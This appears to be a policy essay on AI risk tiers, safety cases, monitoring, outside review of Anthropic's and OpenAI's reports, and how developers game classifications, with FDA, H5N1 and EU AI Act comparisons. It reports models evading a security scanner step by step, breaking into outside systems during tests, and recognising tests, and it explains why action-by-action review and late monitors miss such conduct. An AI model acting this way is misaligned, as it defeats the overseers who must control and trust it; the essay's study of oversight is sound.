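OpenAI first had to apply this rule in the summer of 2026, to its model Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August. On 1 September it announced the rating and its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

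This was a significant delay, but not a complete halt. Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on when a model counts as Critical and whether smaller-scale work counts as "further development". OpenAI decides both. A clearer rule would specify which kinds of training must stop as soon as the company suspects a model is Critical, and who can restart them.

OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards also shows why a single figure can't settle such an argument. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, much better than the 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in 12. The argument therefore also relies on classifiers, restricted access to the most advanced abilities, and closer monitoring of risky accounts.

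In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework, which no longer fitted the systems it was building, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. It still used the April 2025 thresholds to rate Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, said that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI wants this documentation to grow into full safety arguments, but doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

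### When an agent is too fast for approval

Many tiers for agents also specify what people must do while the agent works. In a simple mapping, people would stay in control and make the important decisions at high risk. At medium risk, a person would approve each action the system proposes. At low risk, people would supervise and step in when something goes wrong.

The middle step fails when an agent acts faster than people can review. An agent that takes one action every ten seconds takes 8,640 a day. If a careful review takes two minutes, one person can do 240 in an eight-hour shift, so the company would need 36 reviewers for a single agent.

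The company could require human approval for only the riskiest 2% of actions, or about 173 a day, which one person could handle. But software would have to select those actions, and if it missed a dangerous one, the reviewer would not see it.

Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss their combined effect. OpenAI describes a model that bypassed a security scanner through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to circumvent the scanner. OpenAI paused its internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

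Supervision avoids the queue of approvals, but it works only if people can stop the agent in time. OpenAI's newer monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to Constantin. By November, OpenAI could stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). If the alert took the full 30 minutes, the agent in the example would complete 180 actions before anyone knew of a problem and three or four more before it stopped. That delay may be acceptable if the agent edits files that have backups, but not if it sends payments or mixes chemicals.

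OpenAI also uses automatic blocking. When its misalignment monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. If the customer is using the model through their own software, the task stops. Stopping is the safer default when there may be nobody watching. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

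The simple mapping therefore needs to account for speed and whether people can reverse an action. A fast agent can work within limits that software enforces, as at Hsu and colleagues' T4 level, while a person approves the few irreversible actions. If a task is too dangerous for supervision and too fast for approval, the tier should either require the agent to slow down or prohibit the task.

### Safeguards that were not running

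In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had been off on contractor traffic for 11 months. Classifiers are part of the ASL-3 protections Anthropic has promised to maintain. Its policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so traffic without classifiers is not always a breach. But an exemption is safe only if somebody deliberately grants it and makes sure other protections are adequate.

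A reviewer using either a fixed list or a safety argument could have missed this gap. An inspector who asked whether Anthropic had classifiers would have correctly marked that requirement as met. A safety argument could have described how well the classifiers worked and still been wrong about how much traffic they screened.

OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026, when an unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring was not running on that model because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. This kind of failure is a particular danger in a tier system, because underestimating a model's capability can also leave it without the safeguards that would have caught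 the mistake.

The company has since broadened its coverage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), reports that OpenAI now monitors every internal use in which a model has tools, because it found that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. The version of this monitoring that OpenAI announced in August adds about 20% to the computing required.

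Even isolation can be missing without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. An outside partner had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

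Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While collecting material for an outside review by METR, it came across transcripts that the scan had missed, and only then found the fourth. Preparing for the review had exposed a gap in the company's own search before METR started on those transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

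A developer could find many such gaps by regularly testing every route into the model, including those that contractors and employees use, with a harmless request designed to trigger the classifier. If nothing blocked the request, engineers could learn of the gap within a day. This would cost far less than continuous monitoring.

### Inspections, incident reports and outside review

Device makers face checks that they do not control. The FDA can send inspectors into a factory to examine its records. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. They must also report a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Under an equivalent rule for AI, developers would have to report a missing safeguard on a dangerous model as a malfunction.

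This rule matters more for AI than for devices, because harm from a device usually appears in a patient whom doctors are already watching. If someone used a model to plan a biological attack, there might be no visible harm until the attack. A regulator that relied on injury reports would not find out that classifiers had been missing for 11 months.

Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to discuss noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from its earlier description. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside organisation checks whether the company has followed its main procedures. A company without these measures might not have disclosed the classifier gap. But the annual check does not cover whether the safeguards worked, and a gap can last longer than the interval between reports.

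Outside experts have also begun to review the safety arguments. In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

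The review shows that outsiders can find weaknesses in an argument even when they accept its conclusion. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, the argument will weaken as they improve, whether or not anyone changes a safeguard. But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

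METR had much more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, but it means that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the main evidence. METR was at least able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and describe the ones that mattered.

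Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has also been able to require one. The trust must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

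OpenAI is trying a closer form of review, in which outside assessors will work in a secure environment on its premises. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, it names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. The arrangements include procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors on site should be more likely than readers of a finished report to discover that a safeguard is not running. However, unlike FDA inspectors, they are there at the company's invitation.

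## Drawing the boundaries between tiers and settling disputes about them

Assessors inside a company can check that a safeguard is running, but it may be the wrong safeguard if the company put the model in the wrong tier. Most systems are easy to place. Disputes are about the few near a boundary, where test results are unclear and the higher tier is expensive.

### A rule for doubtful cases

Suppose a regulator suspects that a model could help criminals carry out a serious cyberattack, but isn't sure. Let *p* be the probability that the model has this capability, *H* the harm that stricter oversight would avert if it does, and *C* the cost of that oversight. The developer pays C whether or not the suspicion is right, but the oversight averts H only if it is right. The expected benefit is therefore p × H, and the higher tier is worth it when p × H is greater than C. Dividing both sides by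 H gives the rule:

p > C/H

If the oversight costs $20 million and would avert $2 billion of harm, the ratio of cost to harm (C/H) is 1%. The regulator should then choose the higher tier whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%, even if the model is probably harmless.

This is why "we cannot rule it out" can be a reasonable trigger. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models like this one are dangerous, and that a test catches 90 of them and never flags a harmless model. Then 910 models pass, ten of them dangerous. A model that passes still has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, which is just enough to justify the higher tier. If the test missed only five dangerous models, the chance would fall to about 0.6% and the lower tier would be right. A developer that wants the lower tier therefore has a reason to build a better test.

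Anthropic reasoned in a similar way when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and OpenAI has also raised a model's rating because it could not rule a capability out. Nobody can rule a capability out completely, so developers need to set a probability below which they will treat it as ruled out. The right threshold depends on what the higher tier requires. The costs in the table are illustrative, and each measure is assumed, for simplicity, to avert the same $2 billion of harm.

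| Measure | Cost | Worth it if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of suspicious accounts | $2 million | 0.1% |
| Stronger security and vetting of users | $20 million | 1% |
| A long delay to the release | $500 million | 25% |

A faint suspicion can justify monitoring without justifying a delay. When a tier bundles all three measures, the regulator must impose all of them or none, which makes disputes about the boundary more bitter than necessary.

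H is easy to overstate because it includes only the harm that the oversight would avert. If an attack would cost $20 billion and the safeguards would stop one attempt in ten, H is $2 billion. If the attackers could switch to a competitor's unprotected model, H might be close to zero. A single company can reasonably take this into account, but if every developer reasons this way, none of them adopts the safeguards, even though they could prevent the attack if they all did.

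The rule also ignores that the developer bears most of C while strangers bear most of H, so a company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold much too high. And it treats a 1% chance of losing $2 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $20 million, but most people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which society might not recover.

If another month of testing would settle the question for $1 million, the regulator should usually pay for it before imposing a permanent requirement, and keep temporary safeguards in place in the meantime. But there is no formula for p. Two experts who have seen the same results may estimate it at 0.5% and 5%, on opposite sides of the line, so somebody has to decide whose estimate counts.

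### Margins, early warnings and measurement error

A *safety margin* is the gap between the level at which a system becomes dangerous and the lower level at which the stricter rules start. How large it should be depends partly on how accurate the tests are.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a true ability of 50 on a 100-point scale, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model that scores 45 has a 16% chance of having a true ability above 50. To get that chance down to 1%, the regulator would have to draw the line at about 38. If the higher tier were so burdensome that only a 25% chance justified it, the line could be at about 47, so the C/H rule determines the margin as well as the tier.

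The margin must also allow for progress between tests. If models or the tools around them improve by two points a month and the next test is three months away, the working line drops by another six points, from 38 to 32. Testing more often would allow a smaller margin but would cost more and leave less time for each test.

An *early-warning threshold* avoids some of this trade-off. When a model reaches the lower mark, the developer tests it more closely and starts preparing safeguards, but the more burdensome requirements wait for the higher mark. Anthropic made a change of this kind in October 2024 to its original policy, which had automatically raised safety standards when a model showed signs of being able to copy and sustain itself. The company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation, because it no longer thought these abilities called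 for ASL-3 at the level it had first considered.

A margin based on random error doesn't help if the test is wrong in the same direction every time. For example, testers who prompt a model badly will underestimate its abilities however often they repeat the test. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by requiring a sixfold buffer, measured in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large a buffer should be. It now has to argue, without a fixed numerical margin, that a model's risk is acceptable. The old figure was probably somewhat arbitrary, but a company under commercial pressure can more easily persuade itself that a model is far enough below a line when no number defines "far enough".

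Some tests also lack tasks hard enough to show the limits of a model's abilities. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. A high score on such a test establishes only a minimum level of ability, so nobody can calculate a margin from it. METR used other evidence, including trends from earlier models and some information from Anthropic, to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

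### Two older disputes

In 2011, research groups in the Netherlands and the United States reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between mammals. They had worked in *enhanced BSL-3* laboratories, which add protections to the usual BSL-3 requirements. Some scientists thought this was far too little and wanted BSL-4, because natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections and an escaped strain that spread easily might start a pandemic.

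Defenders of enhanced BSL-3 replied that vaccines and antiviral drugs for H5N1 existed, whereas BSL-4 is mainly for pathogens without them. Critics doubted that anyone could produce and distribute enough vaccine in time. Defenders also argued that the extra protections were adequate and that too few BSL-4 laboratories existed to do the research needed to prepare for a natural pandemic.

Better data on the virus could not have settled this argument by itself, because the two sides also disagreed about how likely an escape was, how much BSL-4 would reduce that chance, and how useful the research would be. In terms of the rule, they disagreed about p, H and C.

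Flu researchers voluntarily suspended the work in January 2012 and resumed it about a year later. By then, Canada's public health agency had called for its highest containment level, equivalent to BSL-4. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) chose enhanced BSL-3 in 2013, and its 2026 draft rules keep that level as a minimum. Each agency had final authority, NIH over the American researchers it funded and the Canadian agency within Canada. Laboratories in each country had a rule to follow, but the two rules required different containment for the same virus.

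The dispute over clinical decision software was whether to regulate it as a medical device at all. Developers compared these programs to the textbooks doctors consult, which don't need FDA approval. Others worried that a busy doctor might follow a recommendation without being able to check it.

Congress's 2016 exclusion covers advice that a health professional can independently review, but Congress left FDA to say what counts as independent review. FDA interpreted the exclusion narrowly in its 2022 guidance. Software would generally still be a device if it gave a risk score or a single specific recommendation, or if it warned staff of an emergency such as sepsis. Developers objected that Congress had not written these limits into the law, and an industry group asked FDA to withdraw the guidance. In January 2026 FDA relaxed its position on some software that gives a single recommendation when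 only one option is clinically appropriate.

Congress therefore settled the principle, while FDA has decided how it applies to most products. FDA's guidance isn't legally binding, and a company could ask a court to reject FDA's reading of the law. But a company that will need FDA's permission for its next product may prefer to follow the guidance. This arrangement gave developers a way to complain and FDA a way to change its position, although the change took more than three years.

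### What Anthropic's automated-research threshold measures

AI companies have no equivalent of NIH or FDA to settle such questions. The most important boundary dispute of 2026 was about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold the company had written for itself.

The threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research, which it finds easier to assess than fields such as energy or weapons development. Faster AI research could also lead very quickly to the other dangers its policy covers.

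Under the July 2026 text, a model can reach the threshold in two ways. The first is that it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is that the company finds "dramatic acceleration", which requires it to observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. The normal rate is both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling and that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

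Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If a developer trains with three times as much compute in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

This test is much harder to meet than it sounds. If compute still grows threefold, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient to make up the rest. That is three years of normal improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year.

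Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive they would have to be. She assumes that discoveries depend equally on researchers' work and the computing power for experiments. With fixed computing power, finding improvements three times as fast would take nine times as much work. She allows for a range of about four to nine times, and thinks the present figure might be around ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. She calls this very uncertain, but it is close to the twelvefold boost that Anthropic staff have informally reported.

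On the same assumptions, if AI let researchers do five times as much work, algorithms would improve about 2.2 times as fast as normal, but overall progress would be only about 1.6 times as fast. Research inside a company could therefore change enormously before overall progress doubled, so the doubling test is a poor early warning, even if it is a sensible definition of dramatic acceleration.

### How the wording changed

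Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since introducing the third version of its policy in February 2026. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that some were substantive and meant to better reflect its original intent.

The July revision addressed a harder case. Suppose good ideas had become so scarce that progress would have slowed to half its former rate without AI, and AI tools exactly made up the difference. AI would have doubled the pace of progress from what it would otherwise have been, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there would be a strong argument for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the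 work further. It admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The explanation makes sense if runaway progress is the danger. But even in the case it excluded, the company would depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could suddenly double if the other sources of slowdown disappeared. A lower threshold for that case would be useful. The policy acknowledges that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible but doesn't add one for automated research.

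The timing was also awkward, because the revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date of the models that METR later assessed. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company made such a change to clarify its test or to suit itself, which is a good reason to require outside approval.

### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

Before the July revision, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used its models. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of later evidence,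 including its own tests.

Anthropic's August report concluded that the models still didn't meet the threshold. AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to a news report carried by Webull, the company was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

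The private version of the report put the acceleration closer to the threshold of two than the public wording suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". No available test is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought the models were further from the threshold than they were.

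METR concluded in November that the July models might have crossed "their early warning threshold". It was probably referring to the doubling test, since Anthropic's policy has no separate, lower threshold for automated research. If so, METR was treating the doubling as a sign that danger may be approaching rather than as the point at which a catastrophe becomes likely, which would explain how it could also call the risk low.

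METR's accompanying assessment measured the pace of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on an index of AI benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration at the time, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

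News coverage left out some of this detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's overall judgement was also "around twice", but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

If 1.9 is the middle estimate and the errors are spread roughly as the interval suggests, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Under the C/H rule, Anthropic should therefore adopt any safeguard that costs less than 40% of the harm it would avert, whether the best estimate is 1.9 or 2.1.

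Before METR published its report, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra went further, concluding from the report and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. She thought that progress was about twice as fast and that automation was probably the main reason it remained so. This was her own opinion. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

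Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the policy's wording is ambiguous. If "the rate we'd expect" means the rate without significant help from AI, METR's figures don't quite show a doubling. Suppose progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would still be about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has sped it up by a factor of only about 1.6. But reading the phrase this way would make the separate requirement about automation almost redundant, and Anthropic may not have intended it.

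The choice of historical baseline also matters. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores improved two to three times as fast as those of other models. The threshold compares current progress with the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR's baseline covers 19 months in which reasoning models were becoming common. If progress over that period averaged 10 points a year but reached 12 at its fastest sustained rate, a current rate of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest rate.

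Evidence from inside the company can also change the answer. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic had not released. An outside expert who had studied every public benchmark could therefore have missed it.

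"Plausibly crossed" seems a better description than "not yet" or "already crossed", based on the evidence METR was allowed to publish. The redacted evidence might justify a firmer answer.

### What Anthropic paused in November

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down. It delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). The company wanted time to improve security. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that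 Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

These were substantial steps, but they don't settle the dispute about the threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents Anthropic's actions as voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, and says the company hopes to formalise these steps over time. Crossing the threshold would not by itself have required a delay, because the policy makes delay compulsory only in certain situations that depend on competitors. So Anthropic went further than its threshold required, but it can reverse the voluntary steps without showing that anything has fallen back below the threshold.

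Amodei proposes that a US law should contain five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in companies
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- measures to pace the most advanced AI development

He still considers a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable. In September he argued for evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. In a second commentary, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Amodei also thinks that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, but considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate.

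A legal limit on the speed of progress would need an agreed way to measure that speed. Anthropic and METR spent months on that problem with access to internal data, and they still could not say with confidence whether progress had doubled. If Congress copied the doubling test into law, companies and regulators would have the same arguments about baselines, with much more money at stake. Regulators could more easily enforce limits on things an inspector can count, such as the computing power a company lets AI agents use for research without human approval. These limits would track danger less precisely, so regulators would have to revise them often.

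### Who should decide

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company therefore sets the threshold, gathers most of the evidence and decides whether its models have crossed it.

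Developers have the best evidence and can act on it quickly. Their staff can also object. Anthropic must give the full risk report to at least 200 employees, though until July its policy required sharing it with everyone who had regular clearance. But these employees work for the company whose product is at stake, and many may own shares in it.

The rule for outside review is partly circular. Review is required only for models past the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic decides which models those are. If it wrongly decides that a model has not crossed the threshold, the review that could catch the error is not required. The trust can still request one, which is an important protection, but a better rule would require review whenever a model has plausibly crossed the threshold.

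Outside reviewers can correct a company's mistakes, as METR did with the survey, but they depend on the company for evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent more than eleven weeks assessing Anthropic's research, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held around 15 interviews. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

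The reviewers also had no power to act on their findings. METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold, but this did not oblige Anthropic to do anything.

A regulator could require the evidence and apply the same line to every developer, so that a careful company would not lose out to a careless one. Amodei moved in this direction in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory testing for several dangers, including automated research. Critics may suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to protect its lead, and a regulator should take that possibility seriously when deciding what to require of smaller developers.

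Regulators make mistakes too, as NIH did when it suspended experiments on microbes that posed little risk to the public. A new AI agency would also struggle to hire people who could judge the evidence. The H5N1 and software disputes suggest that the agency would be useful mainly for its authority to give an answer, explain it and revise it later, rather than for superior knowledge.

The best arrangement would probably divide the work. A regulator would set the threshold and approve any change to its wording. The developer would supply the evidence, and outside experts with full access would estimate the probability that the model had crossed the threshold. The regulator would then make the final decision by a fixed deadline and publish its reasons, with secret details removed. It would not need to repeat every test.

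The deadline matters because AI changes much faster than flu research or medical software. On 5 November, METR published its conclusions about models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic really was progressing at twice its former rate, it made about as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in 32. The less burdensome safeguards should therefore apply as soon as it is plausible that a model has crossed the threshold, and stay on while the experts argue. The regulator could reserve a long delay or a ban for cases where the evidence is stronger or the possible harm is much greater.

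## How classifications are gamed and how to prevent it

Developers can game a classification because they usually supply the system's description, the measurements and most of the test results, and can change any of them. A regulator can therefore put a system in the wrong tier even with clear thresholds, expert advice and a firm deadline.

The rules should encourage some moves to a lower tier. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, for example, software that judges companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets isn't high-risk, whereas software that scores individuals generally is. A provider that removes individual scoring from its product to escape the stricter rules has lowered the risk, because its software can no longer lead to anyone being unfairly denied a personal loan. A provider that keeps the feature under another name is gaming the rules.

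Many cases also fall in a grey area, where a company lawfully takes the easiest route available and the rules allow more risk than they should. Some of the worst harm from medical devices happened this way. The table groups these cases by what the company changes.

| What changes | Device example | AI example | Evidence of deliberate gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A wellness claim for a product that people use medically | A provider's own finding that its system is not high-risk | Proven for a few devices, too early to tell under the EU rule |
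| Comparison | A chain of predicates that drifts away from the original device | A model that testers compare only with the previous version | Little, since the practice is mostly lawful, but the harm is well documented |
| Measured quantity | An implant labelled for slightly less time in the body | Training compute just under a threshold | No good public evidence |
| Test | Laboratory conditions that are kinder than real use | Half-hearted testing, or a model that recognises tests | Strong for test recognition, weak for deliberate under-testing |

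### Changing the description

One of the few cases to reach a criminal court involved a sinus implant. FDA cleared Acclarent's Stratus as a spacer that holds a sinus open and releases saline, but prosecutors argued that the company had always meant it to deliver a steroid, which FDA had not cleared it to do. In 2016 a jury convicted two former executives of misdemeanours for distributing the device unlawfully. It acquitted them of fraud, so even a criminal trial did not establish that they meant to deceive anyone.

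Wellness claims are harder to police because a low-risk product for general health can lawfully avoid FDA's device requirements altogether. In July 2025 FDA warned WHOOP, which makes wearable sensors, that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device, but WHOOP maintained that it was a wellness feature. In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance so that some wearables that estimate blood pressure can count as wellness products, provided their makers avoid medical claims. Because this revision brought FDA closer to WHOOP's position, it would be unfair to call the company's choice proven gaming.

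But the sensor takes the same reading however the product is labeled, and a user with high blood pressure may rely on it either way. Users may also rely on a chatbot that tells them not to treat its answers as medical advice. Regulators could ask makers of products near the boundary to survey their customers. If a large share of customers used a "wellness" product to decide whether to see a doctor or change a dose, the regulator could treat that as the intended use.

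Driver-assistance systems raise the same problem with autonomy. The car industry grades automation from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system steers and brakes while the driver supervises constantly, and from Level 3 upwards the car drives itself at least some of the time. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3. Tesla has classified the Full Self-Driving software it sells as Level 2, so customers can use it without the permits that a driverless taxi company needs.

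Tesla's Level 2 label is accurate only if drivers supervise. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to strengthen their checks on driver attention, after the federal road-safety regulator had investigated crashes involving inattentive drivers. Two years later, California's motor vehicle department ruled that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading. These decisions show that Tesla advertised a higher degree of autonomy than it declared, though not that it chose Level 2 in bad faith. A regulator could forbid such a mismatch without having to prove a motive. It could also make the lower level conditional on records of attentive supervision, as Hsu and colleagues propose for AI agents in banks.

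The EU AI Act relies on the provider's own description more openly. Under Article 6(3), a system with a listed high-risk use can still avoid the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing the human judgement behind them
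- it does preparatory work

Software that converts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks the applicants should not. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, without prior approval.

The main protection is a public EU database in which a provider that uses the exemption must register its system. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendments would have removed this duty, but according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Council and the European Parliament kept it after the EU's data protection bodies objected. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does simplify the entry. Providers must still give the system's intended purpose and the condition they rely on, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* shows. They no longer have to supply a short summary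 of why the system isn't high-risk or a list of the countries where it is available, both of which appear in Statewatch's *Annex II*.

Dropping the summary was a mistake. It saves providers little work, because they must still document their full assessment before the system goes on sale and hand it over if a national authority asks. A journalist or a rival company could have read the summary and noticed if the reasoning was absurd. Now an authority has to request the full document, and it may have no reason to suspect one entry among thousands. How much this matters is unknown, because the exemption only starts to apply in December 2027, along with the other rules for listed uses.

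The Commission's draft guidelines would close some loopholes. A provider might split a recruitment system into one module that extracts facts from applications, another that scores them and a third that sorts the list, then claim that each performs a procedural task. The guidelines would treat the modules as a single system if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The same principle would cover groups of AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't by itself qualify a system for the exemption, although the reviewer's role can help to show that the software's task is preparatory. Functions that are truly separate from the high-risk system could still be exempt.

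The 2026 amendments contain another useful protection, for AI built into regulated products. Such AI can be high-risk if it is a "safety component", a term the European Union narrowed to exclude software used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance. By itself, this change would reward a company for describing an automatic braking system as a comfort feature. But under another clause, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so the braking system would qualify however the company described it.

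### Changing the comparison

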